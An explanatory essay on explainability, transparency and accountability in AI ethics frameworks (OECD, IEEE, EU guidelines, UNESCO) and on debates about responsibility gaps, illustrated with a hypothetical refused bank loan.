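# Explainability and accountability in AI ethics frameworks: turning principles into technical transparency

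## Accountability, responsibility, transparency and explainability

Explainability and accountability are requirements that governments, professional bodies and companies often place on artificial intelligence (AI). Explainability means that people can understand why an AI system produced a given output, and accountability means that someone must answer for that output. Both appear in AI ethics frameworks, which are mostly lists of principles such as transparency, fairness, safety and privacy. Transparency is the most common principle. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper on what was then a draft standard from the engineering association IEEE, cites a survey that found transparency in 73 of 84 sets of guidelines.

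Before engineers can implement a principle, someone has to turn it into a record, a test, a notice or a model simple enough to follow. The first step is to define the terms, because the frameworks use the same half-dozen words in different senses.

### A refused loan

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a self-employed courier applies online for a €12,000 bank loan to replace her van. The bank scores her application with a model it bought from a supplier, which trained it on the repayment histories of other lenders' customers. The model uses 30 inputs from her application form and credit file to estimate her probability of default at 0.23. The bank refuses anyone above 0.20, a cut-off its credit committee chose. A loan officer with the power to override sees the score and a recommendation to refuse, and confirms the refusal. The bank writes to tell the courier that she does not meet its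 lending criteria. Under its contract with the bank, the supplier keeps the model's inner workings secret.

Nobody knows yet that one of the 30 inputs was wrong. Her credit file still lists a €900 debt as unpaid, although she settled it months earlier. With the correct entry, the model would have returned 0.18 and the bank would have lent to her.

Under the EU's AI Act, the supplier is the provider because it develops or supplies the system, and the bank is the deployer because it uses the system to make decisions. An officer who interviewed the courier might have asked about the debt and looked at her receipt. The online form has no field for receipts. An essay on the American Philosophical Association's Blog of the APA (2023) points out that a lending program cannot take in kinds of data it was not built to receive. The essay also warns against nostalgia for human lenders, who may be prejudiced,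 and adds that a model built on prejudiced decisions will repeat them.

### What it takes to hold someone to account

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is whoever receives the account, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. This definition is narrower than common usage, in which "accountable" is often a compliment meaning roughly "well run". Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He was writing about European Union institutions, but researchers who study algorithms have since widely adopted his definition.

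The actor first tells the forum what it did and why. The forum then questions the actor about the facts or the legitimacy of its conduct, and finally passes judgment. Scholars have disputed whether the threat of a penalty belongs in the definition of accountability. Bovens thinks it does, because the possibility of a penalty, even one that is never imposed, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because some forums have no formal power to punish. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot impose fines but still obtain redress.

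If the bank publishes a forty-page description of its credit model on its website, the document is useful but only partly satisfies the informing stage of accountability. The bank has not addressed it to a particular forum and may not have been obliged to write it. Readers cannot make the bank reply, and the bank faces no consequences if they dislike what they find. Bovens explicitly says that transparency is a prerequisite for accountability but does not amount to it. If the courier complains to a financial ombudsman who requires the bank to justify the refusal, asks follow-up questions and can publish a finding against it, the bank is being held accountable, even if it never published the description.

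Consultation also differs from accountability in this sense, which concerns past conduct. A bank that asks customers for their views before buying a model may choose a better one, but in doing so it does not justify its conduct, and nobody judges it.

### Responsibility, blame and liability

"Who is responsible for the refusal?" can mean at least three things. The first is whose job something was. For example, somebody at the bank has the task of checking that the model still predicts well, whether or not anything goes wrong. The second is who deserves moral blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions that most accounts share: the person had some control over the outcome, could have known what might follow, and was free to act differently. The third is who is legally liable and must pay or put things right.

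The answers are often different people. The encyclopedia entry retells a case from the computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn, in which a programmer was assigned to write code to move an X-ray device up and down a pole. The programmer solved that problem without considering that a patient might be underneath. A technician later lowered the device to table height and crushed a patient who was still there. Gotterbarn holds that the programmer had a moral duty to think about how people would use the machine, whatever the law required.

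Liability can also exist without blame. Under strict liability, a party must compensate the victim even if nobody shows that it was careless. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes liable parties, who compensate victims, from accountable parties, who answer for the harm. An insurer can settle a liability by paying the victim, without anyone explaining what happened.

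In the courier's case, the loan officer's job was to review the recommendation. Blame is harder to assign here, because the officer saw a score and could not know that a stale debt had decided it. If nobody else meets the conditions for blame either, there is what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

### Transparency, explainability, interpretability and traceability

Transparency means that people with reason to ask can get relevant, true information about a system and how it was made. A bank is transparent if it tells applicants that a model bought from a vendor scores them, which data the model uses and how often its predictions turn out wrong.

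Explainability means that someone can account for a system's outputs in terms that a given person can understand. The courier's refusal is explainable if the bank can tell her that the unpaid debt on her file pushed her over the limit. The explanation has to suit its audience, and a chart that satisfies the supplier's engineers may not help her understand the decision.

An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches its output. Old-fashioned credit scorecards are an example. An applicant gains points for years in business and loses points for each unpaid debt, and the lender refuses anyone below a certain total, which an officer could check by hand.

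Traceability means having records from which someone can reconstruct a system's data, design choices and individual decisions. A bank's refusal of credit to a courier is traceable if, a year later, the bank can produce the courier's credit file as it stood that day, the model version and cut-off score it used, and the name of the officer who confirmed the result.

A system can have accountability, responsibility, transparency or explainability without the others. A bank might log all its numbers but be unable to interpret them, or use a scorecard that is easy to understand but keep it secret.

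Published definitions differ, which confuses engineers who have to satisfy two frameworks. The US standards agency NIST, in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), ties transparency to "what happened", explainability to "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability to "why" it made that decision and what the output means to the user. Machine-learning engineers more often use interpretability to mean the simplicity of the model itself. In the IEEE draft that Winfield and colleagues describe, explainability is the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts. The draft also requires all transparency to be honest, so a reassuring falsehood does not count as transparency.

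If a model is not interpretable, its users can turn to a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. One kind is feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the output, such as how much of the 0.23 came from the debt and how much from a short trading history. SHAP and LIME are the best-known feature attribution methods. Another kind is the counterfactual explanation, which states what changes to the input would have changed the decision, as in "with no unpaid debt on your file, we would have lent". Because a post-hoc explanation comes from outside the model, it can describe the model incorrectly. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the system did.

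Two further terms, contestability and recourse, describe what the courier can do next. Contestability is her ability to show that the decision is wrong and have it reversed, here by proving that she paid the debt. Recourse is her ability to get a different decision by changing her circumstances, perhaps by paying off a credit card. Advice on recourse would be a poor substitute for contestability in her case, because her finances were already in order.

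### Three sources of opacity

The supplier's model is a small neural network. Each of its first 100 units multiplies the 30 inputs by weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A second layer of 100 units does the same with the first layer's outputs, and a final unit combines the second layer's outputs into one probability. Including one constant per unit, the model has (30 × 100 + 100) + (100 × 100 + 100) + (100 + 1) = 13,301 adjustable numbers. A training program, not a person, set their values by starting from random ones and repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the error on past borrowers.

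The supplier's engineers can print all 13,301 numbers and repeat every multiplication without finding a line that corresponds to a rule about debts. The debt entry acts through thousands of weights at once, and its effect depends on the other 29 inputs. A model's behaviour also depends partly on chance. Cooper and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing only the order of the training examples made a tumour-detection model's performance surprisingly variable. Larger models are harder to understand. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly, finds that how and why general-purpose models behave in certain ways is often hard to predict "even for developers".

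Trade secrecy can make a model opaque regardless of its technical complexity. Even a scorecard with ten rules is opaque if its owner keeps it secret. If a bank cannot inspect a model's weights because the supplier will not disclose them, a contract clause or a court order could give it access.

A third obstacle is the reader's lack of expertise. Even with the full technical documentation, the courier may still not understand why the bank refused her, though a trained analyst might work it out within an hour. She needs a better explanation or a competent adviser.

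Real cases mix these sources of opacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes American judges who relied on risk scores for sentencing and parole without fully understanding how the software calculated them, in part because the algorithm was proprietary. A practical way to separate the sources is to imagine that the supplier gave a skilled engineer everything it has on the system. Anything the engineer still could not explain would be opacity in the model itself. This exercise is worth doing early because suppliers have an interest in letting secrecy be mistaken for complexity.

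### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability. She drew on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that a person is to blame for a harm when their faulty action caused it, and identified four features of computing that make such blame hard to assign. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later revisited these features for machine learning.

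When many people contribute to a system, it is hard to tell who caused a harm, which is known as the problem of many hands. The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, contributing to the deaths of three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, overconfidence in the software and weak follow-up on accident reports, and the investigators found it hard to blame any single person. Machine learning adds the people who collect the data, frame the task, train the model, or build the ready-made component that somebody else adapts. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing a harm through all these contributors as a solvable technical problem.

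Calling software errors "bugs" obscures who is at fault, because if errors are inevitable in any large program, no particular error seems to be anyone's failing. But once a good debugging tool exists, an error it would have caught no longer seems inevitable, and missing it looks like negligence. Machine learning makes errors easier to excuse, because some error is inherent in statistical methods. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94 per cent, whose developers can dismiss each missed tumour as part of the expected 6 per cent error. The courier's bank could offer the same excuse, but it would be a bad one, because a stale credit entry is an error in a record that somebody keeps.

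Blaming the computer puts a machine in the place of a person who should be answerable. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet in a shooting. By contrast, the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed treating artificial agents as accountable but not responsible, much as people treat dogs, and correcting them by modifying or deleting them. The philosopher Deborah Johnson objected that this draws attention away from the people who build and deploy the machine. Her objection seems right for a credit model under Bovens's definition. The bank can retrain or delete the model, but the model cannot justify lending policy to an ombudsman, and deleting it does not give the courier an answer.

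Ownership without liability lets a company hold strong rights over software while disclaiming responsibility for the harm it causes. In 1996 these disclaimers appeared in shrink-wrap licences; now they appear in terms of service. Suppliers also cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for whoever can best prevent the harm, so that victims no longer bear the cost of "bad luck". This would compensate victims even if responsibility remained unclear among the many people involved, but it would not by itself produce an explanation.

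### Who would ask what

Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, argue that a system is transparent only to people in a particular role, to the degree that its structure can settle the questions they legitimately ask in that role. They tested the idea on a recruitment tool that a municipality was about to adopt. A candidate wants to know why she was rejected, a recruiter how the scores arise, and an auditor whether all candidates are treated equally. The questions in the courier's case differ by role in a similar way.

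| Who asks | What they would ask |
|---|---|
| The applicant | Why did the bank refuse me? Which facts about me counted, and are they correct? Who can reverse the decision? If it stands, what would I have to change? |
| The loan officer | How reliable is this score for someone self-employed? What does the model leave out? When should I override it, and will the bank back me if I do? |
| The regulator | Does the bank refuse some groups more often without good reason? Whose repayment records did the supplier use? Who tested the model before the bank switched it on, and what did they find? |
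| The investigator | Which version of the model ran that day, on which inputs, with which cut-off? What did the officer see? Where did the wrong entry come from, who could have caught it, and how many other applicants did it happen to? |

Neither company can answer the applicant's "why" alone. The supplier knows how the model weighs a debt but has no information about the applicant. The bank has her file and chose the cut-off, but cannot see inside the model. Brännström and colleagues stress that such questions span the boundary between provider and deployer, and that the information has to exist before any method of explanation can deliver it. If the bank overwrites her credit file each night and keeps no copy, the investigator will not find out which inputs the model received, however good the explanation software is.

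## Reading what the principles documents ask for

Four documents recur in discussions of AI ethics. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted a Recommendation on AI in 2019 and revised it in 2024. Also in 2019, the IEEE published *Ethically Aligned Design*, and an expert group appointed by the European Commission issued ethics guidelines. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its own recommendation in 2021. None is binding law, so the courier could not take the bank to court for ignoring them. But legislators, standards committees and company policy teams borrow their wording, and small differences in it change how much a bank or its supplier would have to build.

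### The OECD Recommendation

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post about the Recommendation's revision, reports that 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed it by 2024. Endorsement is a political commitment to do one's best. The post describes this as an advantage because each government can adapt the principles to its own circumstances.

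Governments sign up to the OECD's principles, but much of the work falls to "AI actors", which the OECD defines as anyone who plays an active part in an AI system's life cycle, including those who deploy or operate it. In the courier's case, that includes the supplier, the bank and arguably the loan officer. The OECD expects each to act according to its role but doesn't specify which tasks belong to which role.

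Principle 1.3, on transparency and explainability, covers four kinds of information. The G20 (2019) reproduced the original wording in an annex to a ministerial statement, so readers can easily compare it with the current text.

| Purpose of the information | 2019 wording | Wording since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General understanding | Information about AI systems in general | The same, including their capabilities and limitations |
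| Awareness | Telling people when they are interacting with an AI system, including at work | Unchanged |
| Understanding a result | Whatever enables affected people to understand the outcome | Plain information on data sources, factors, processes "and/or" logic, "where feasible and useful" |
| Challenging a result | Plain information on the factors and logic behind it, for people it affects adversely | Information that enables those people to challenge it, of no specified kind |

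The OECD's 2019 AI principles tied plain language to the ability to challenge a decision. A bank that refused someone a loan should have explained, in words they could follow, which factors and what logic led to the refusal. Since the 2024 update, the plain information is meant to help people understand a decision. Everyone affected should receive it, including people who got their loan, but only where that is feasible and useful. The provision on information for challenging a decision has no such condition, but it no longer specifies what that information should be. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) describes the change as a move from understanding to challenging, but the two versions of the principles show the opposite.

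The revision helps the courier somewhat, because it adds data sources to the list. If the bank had told her that it relied on her credit file, she would have known where to look for the mistake. But "and/or" lets the bank choose what to describe. It could describe only the process, explaining that a model compares each application with those of past borrowers, and never mention the file.

The OECD does not specify whether to judge what is "feasible" before or after a system is chosen. Once the bank has bought a neural network under a secrecy clause, it may be unable to give a full account of the logic, but before the purchase it could have chosen a scorecard. If feasibility is judged after the choice, a developer can loosen its own duty by picking a more opaque model.

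The word "useful" leaves open who must find the information useful. The best clue is in the OECD's commentary, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, which says that source code and datasets may be too complex to be "feasible or useful to understanding an outcome". This suggests that the information should be useful to the person trying to understand the outcome, although the bank would still judge whether it is.

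Another qualifier, "consistent with the state of the art", applies to all of principle 1.3 and recurs in the accountability principle. It can raise or lower the standard. As explanation methods improve, a bank has less excuse for using a poor one from 2019. But if researchers have no reliable method for a certain kind of model, the qualifier excuses the developer from explaining it and gives them no reason to choose a different kind. It is also unclear whether the state of the art would be defined by a standards body, the research literature or the supplier's own engineers.

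The commentary mostly adds to the developer's discretion. The OECD says transparency does not generally extend to source code or proprietary datasets. Explainability may reduce accuracy, because a developer might have to limit the variables to a number people can follow, and it may burden small firms. An organisation that does explain a result "may consider" giving the main factors, the determinant factors, the data or logic behind the result, or the reason why a similar-looking case ended differently. The courier's letter would differ depending on the choice. A list of main factors might put the debt third, after her short trading history and her card balance, while a letter about the determinant factor would tell her that the debt alone had tipped the decision.

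### Traceability moves to accountability

In 2019, the OECD's Principle 1.5, on accountability, was a single sentence stating that AI actors should be accountable for whether their systems worked properly and whether they had respected the other principles. In 2024 the OECD moved two provisions into it from the principle on robustness, security and safety, because it judged that they fit better under accountability. One covers the traceability of datasets, processes and decisions, so that an organisation can analyse a system's outputs and respond to inquiries. The other covers systematic risk management at every phase of the system's life.

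The wording on traceability barely changed, but it moved from safety to accountability, which suggests a different set of records. An engineer who reads "traceability" under a safety heading will probably log whatever helps diagnose failures, such as crashes and error rates. Under accountability, the bank also needs records that help it answer questions about one particular refusal.

The OECD also expanded the provision on risk management. It now mentions co-operation with suppliers and users, and its list of risks includes human rights, labour and intellectual property. The courier's case needs such co-operation, but the duty applies only "as appropriate".

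The OECD's text still lacks much of what Bovens's definition of accountability requires. "Inquiry" implies that somebody asks questions, but the OECD does not identify that person or attach any consequence to a bad answer. Its commentary, *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, defines accountability as the expectation that organisations will make sure their systems work properly and demonstrate it, for example by documenting key decisions or allowing audits "where justified". This definition has an actor but no forum, so a bank could satisfy it by keeping good records that nobody ever reads.

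In 2026 the OECD added its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which sets out six steps for companies, from writing responsible conduct into policies and management systems to remedying harm. The guidance includes practical examples, though the OECD warns that these are not an exhaustive checklist and that some will not fit a given situation.

### The IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*

The IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019) is closer to engineering. Its transparency principle says the basis of a particular decision "should always be discoverable", with no exception for hard cases. It also acknowledges that some systems may defy simple explanation. These positions are compatible if "discoverable" means that an investigator with good logs and several weeks could work out what happened, even if nobody could explain it simply. The IEEE also acknowledges that transparency may take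 up a significant part of the resources for developing a system.

The IEEE lists five groups with different needs. Users want to know what the system is doing and why, while the people who build and certify it need its processes and input data. Accident investigators and courts need evidence, and the public needs grounds for confidence. For three of these groups the committee suggests a mechanism:

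- Users of a care robot could press a "why-did-you-do-that" button, and the robot would explain its last action.
- Certification bodies could see the algorithms and how the developers verified them.
- Investigators could read securely stored sensor and internal data, as they read an aircraft's flight recorder.

The courier doesn't fit neatly into this list. She only receives the result of a model that the bank's staff use, and she has no robot with a button to press.

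The committee's main recommendation is to write standards with "measurable, testable levels of transparency". It evidently considered the principle unfinished without them, and IEEE 7001 was one standard written in response.

The accountability principle requires that systems provide "an unambiguous rationale for decisions made", which is a demand for explainability. A bank's model could print a rationale for every refusal without anyone at the bank having to answer for one. The recommendations under the principle address accountability more directly. They say that legislatures and courts should clarify responsibility and liability, where possible before anyone develops or deploys a system. Creators and operators should register nine kinds of information, including the intended use, the training data, the algorithms and the goals that the training program optimised, so that it is always possible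 to find out who is legally responsible.

An investigator could use such a register to learn that the supplier had trained the credit model on data about other lenders' customers. But the list has no obvious place for the bank's 0.20 cut-off or for what happened to an applicant on a given day. The IEEE also doesn't specify who would run the register or who could read it.

The passage that would help the loan officer most comes from a separate principle, on competence. Under that principle, operators should know when to question or overrule a system, and the organisation should write down when an override might be necessary. A bank that followed this might have told its officers to check any refusal that depended on a single old debt.

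### Explicability and the EU guidelines

In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019), Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls compared six documents containing 47 principles and found that most fitted under four principles familiar from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and justice. They added a fifth, explicability, which combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") with accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?").

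They argue that it should be a separate principle because the other four depend on it. People cannot judge whether a system does good or harm unless they understand what it does. They cannot sensibly hand it a decision without some idea of how it would decide, and they cannot get justice after a serious failure without knowing whom to hold accountable.

The argument is convincing, but "explicability" is an awkward term for anyone writing requirements, because it combines two things that can each exist without the other. A team that reports progress on explicability may have done only the part that software can deliver.

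The EU's expert group, of which Floridi was a member, adopted the term "explicability". In the European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), it is one of four ethical principles and refers mainly to transparency and explainability. Accountability is a separate requirement that covers audits, reporting of harms, trade-offs between principles, and redress.

The group divided transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. For traceability, developers should document the system's decisions and the data and processes behind them, including data gathering and labelling, "to the best possible standard", in the wording reproduced by the EU-funded research project PANELFIT. The stated purpose is to find out why a decision was wrong and prevent the next mistake, which an investigator of the courier's refusal would also want to do.

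Explainability covers both the technical process and the human decisions around it, such as where to use the system. The bank would therefore have to explain how the model weighs a debt and why it uses this model to score self-employed people at all. The group thought that anyone whose life is significantly affected by a system should be able to demand a suitable and timely explanation at a level they can follow. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and telling its users how accurate it is and where it fails.

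When nobody can explain an output, the expert group says that "other explicability measures", such as traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do, "may be required", depending on the context and on how serious an error would be. This fallback is reasonable, but it helps an auditor more than the courier, who wanted a reason and learns only that somebody else could look into the matter. The group set no threshold that the bank could use to decide whether refusing €12,000 for a work vehicle is serious enough to require these measures.

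### UNESCO's Recommendation

The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021, is the most specific of the four about what an individual can do. Under it, organisations should tell people when an AI system makes or informs a decision, which covers the courier's refusal even though a loan officer confirmed it. She should be able to request an explanation. If the decision affects her rights and freedoms, she should also have access to the reasons, and she should be able to make her case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision. In practice, she could send her receipt to a named person at the bank.

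UNESCO also says people should receive a meaningful explanation with a decision, without having to ask, unless the system's effect on them is temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low-risk. Where the threat to human rights is serious, it says transparency may mean sharing code or datasets, which the OECD's commentary generally excludes.

UNESCO requires that ethical and legal responsibility always be traceable to a human being or an existing legal entity, such as a company. This is incompatible with Floridi and Sanders's proposal to treat artificial agents as accountable. UNESCO's only guidance on dividing responsibility between a supplier and a bank is that each should bear what corresponds to its role. It also allows organisations to weigh transparency against privacy, safety and security. A bank that wanted to tell the courier as little as possible could argue that fraudsters would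 exploit a list of factors, and it might still comply with UNESCO's wording.

### What surveys of principles count

*The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019), by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, sorted the contents of 84 guidelines from companies, governments, professional bodies and others into themes. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness (68), responsibility and avoiding harm (60 each), and privacy (47). No theme appeared in all 84. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, compared 36 prominent documents and found transparency and explainability in 94 per cent and accountability in 97 per cent.

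The surveys roughly agree about transparency but appear to differ widely on accountability, since 60 out of 84 is only 71 per cent. Different samples and categories may each explain some of the gap. Jobin and colleagues counted accountability as part of responsibility, while Fjeld and colleagues used a broad accountability theme that included audits, impact assessments and the ability to appeal. The earlier survey's transparency category was just as mixed, covering explainability, interpretability, disclosure and communication. A company that promised to publish its data sources and another that promised an interpretable model would each have added one to the total.

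A count also doesn't measure how strict a document's requirements are. The IEEE's "always" and the OECD's "where feasible and useful" count equally. Repetition can inflate the total, because a survey that included both the original OECD principles and the G20 annex would count the same text twice.

Giardini and Fritz inadvertently show how much such figures depend on labels. They had matched 74 types of regulatory requirement, drawn from AI rules around the world, to the OECD's principles. When the OECD moved risk management under accountability, they re-sorted the requirements, and accountability's share rose to 32 per cent even though the rules had not changed.

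The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt has argued that agreement on principles can hide deep disagreement about what they require. In *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) studied how such differences arise between cultures. They interviewed 14 experts from 10 countries, including Kenya, Bangladesh, Jamaica, New Zealand and France, and asked them to define bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy in their own cultural context.

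The interviewees tended to treat transparency more as a basis for trust than as technical disclosure, and trust requires that people can question a decision and trace where it came from. One described farmers who asked how an AI tool predicted whether it would rain. Nobody could tell them, and they became uncomfortable about sharing their data. Another complained about confident answers that only someone who already knew the answer could check. Several of the differences concerned more than explanation. Privacy, for instance, could belong to a family or community as well as an individual.

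The interviews are weak evidence of national differences. The experts were mostly researchers, founders and people in industry, so the evidence about the farmers is secondhand, and accountability was not among the five values the interviewers asked about. A remark about Māori culture is also attributed to a participant listed under Bangladesh, which suggests a labeling error. The interviews do give engineers a reason to find out what their own users expect, because a feature attribution chart, which would count as transparency in most surveys, would have been little use to the farmers.

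### What the texts leave open

An engineer at the courier's bank who read all four documents would know roughly what kinds of information to provide, but not when the bank had done enough. None of the documents specifies how many applicants must understand an explanation, how closely it must match the model's behaviour, or how long the bank must keep its records. The EU group came closest to a test with its list of self-assessment questions, but organisations judge their own answers. In the table, "not stated" means that someone else has to set the requirement.

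| Document | Who must act | Towards whom | What they must show | When | What would count as proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, as revised in 2024 | Everyone who develops, deploys or operates the system, by role | People who interact with the system or whom it affects; for accountability, not stated | Capabilities and limits; use of AI; inputs, factors or logic where feasible and useful; grounds for a challenge; traceable records | Risk management at every phase; for explanations, not stated | Not stated; the commentary mentions documentation, and audits where justified |
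| IEEE, *Ethically Aligned Design* | Creators and operators; legislatures and courts | Users, certifiers, investigators, courts and the public | The basis of each decision; who is legally responsible; nine kinds of registered information | Legal responsibility before development and deployment, where possible; for explanations, not stated | Not stated; left to future standards |
| EU expert group | Developers and deployers | Affected people, users and auditors | Data, processes and decisions; the human choices around the system; its accuracy and limits | In good time, with no deadline | Answers to self-assessment questions, with no pass mark |
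| UNESCO | Everyone active in the system's life cycle; member states | People subject to a decision; for audits, not stated | Use of AI; reasons for the decision; a person or legal entity responsible | With the decision if its effects are lasting or serious; otherwise on request | Not stated; audits and impact assessments are still to be developed |

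## Deciding who owes an account, and whether it must be an explanation

To apply a principle of accountability to a particular system, someone has to name the actor who must answer for its decisions and the forum that may question that actor. For the courier's loan, the obvious actor is the bank, and the obvious forums are the courier herself and the financial ombudsman. Some philosophers think there may be nobody who can fairly be named as the actor when a machine learns from data.

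### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts with how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does when it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. For example, a candle's owner is responsible if it burns down a house, but its maker is responsible if it explodes. Responsibility depends on control, and the operator has control because the manual describes what the machine will do.

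Machines that learn break this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a Mars rover records how hard it was to cross each kind of terrain, uses those records to choose its route, and drives into a hole. The operator did not command this, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gathered on Mars. In another, an office lift that keeps adapting to traffic strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias defines the responsibility gap as the class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control to take responsibility. He thinks society depends too heavily on such machines to give them up.

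Matthias's argument depends on how precisely a person must foresee a harm. Although the lift's maker could not predict that a particular executive would miss a particular meeting, it could predict that a lift that learns by trial and error would sometimes strand people. It could also have added a rule that no call waits longer than five minutes. Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings.

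The courier's case is also less mysterious than the rover's. Her bank's model stopped learning before the bank bought it, and it responded to an unpaid debt much as its makers would have expected. The error was an outdated entry in a credit file. If nobody is to blame for her refusal, it is because many people were involved and each of them knew so little.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of several problems, and that bureaucracies and companies produced versions of it long before machine learning. They distinguish four gaps, which the courier's case can illustrate.

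| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly be blamed | The supplier, the bank and the loan officer all relied on a debt entry they had no particular reason to doubt |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their conduct to one another | The officer can tell the courier only that the score was too high |
| Public accountability | Citizens' ability to get an explanation from a public body | A state-owned lender uses the same model, and its private supplier refuses to discuss it |
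| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | The supplier's engineers work on accuracy, and nobody thinks it is their job to give applicants a way to correct errors |

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A tool that shows the officer which inputs raised the score would help with moral accountability, but it would not help with engineers who think applicants' complaints are not their responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise advocates of explainable AI who expect better techniques to solve partly social and political problems. They make the same criticism of lawyers who would only rewrite the liability rules.

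They apply Bovens's definition of accountability only to public bodies. But a private bank that must justify itself to an ombudsman is in much the same position, and the definition doesn't exclude it.

### The moral crumple zone

When responsibility is unclear, people often blame whoever was closest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". In her analogy, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

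One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the instrument the operators relied on instead gave a misleading reading. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

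Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, leaving the pilots to handle an emergency with little recent practice at flying by hand. Elish points to certification rules under which an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under these rules, when a handover goes badly, only the pilot can be found to have failed.

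In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misidentified her, and the car's factory-fitted emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Press coverage soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

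Elish does not claim that this always happens. After the Therac-25 radiation overdoses, for example, the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of seeing the fault, and investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the story broke. Her evidence is a few famous accidents and their newspaper coverage, so it cannot establish how common the pattern is, but it does show that the pattern arises when an operator has formal authority, poor information and little practical chance to intervene.

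The courier's loan officer meets all of these conditions. If the refusal became a scandal, the bank could truthfully say that an employee had approved it.

### Those who deny the gap, or don't mind it

Some philosophers accept that gaps exist and are untroubled by them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller that society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even when everyone took reasonable care. On this argument, if engineers make failures as rare as is technically feasible and keep the risk to each individual low, nobody needs to be blamed for the remaining accidents. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes what is in dispute. Engineers have long-established standards of care for bridges, but there is no agreement yet on what reasonable care means for a system whose behaviour depends on its makers, users and data.

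John Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. When every option wrongs somebody, handing the choice to a machine can spare people a heavy burden. This argument might apply to rationing scarce medical treatment, but it is a poor defence of a lender, whose officers can check whether a debt is real without facing such a choice.

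Others deny that there is a gap. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* argues that practices of holding people responsible can adapt to new technology. Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI produces too many responsible people. He imagines a careful lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over and kills a child. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be appalling if he told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong.

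He extends this to everyone who contributed to the harm, however slightly. After a self-driving car crash, the engineers, testers, regulators and owner might all owe the victim an answer. In the courier's case, the list might include the lender that never reported her repayment, the credit bureau, the supplier, the bank's credit committee and the loan officer.

Much of this disagreement is about what responsibility is for. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace it to an older dispute over the importance of "reactive attitudes" such as resentment and gratitude. Someone who thinks responsibility means being a fair target for resentment will find no one responsible in some cases where Kiener finds many people responsible.

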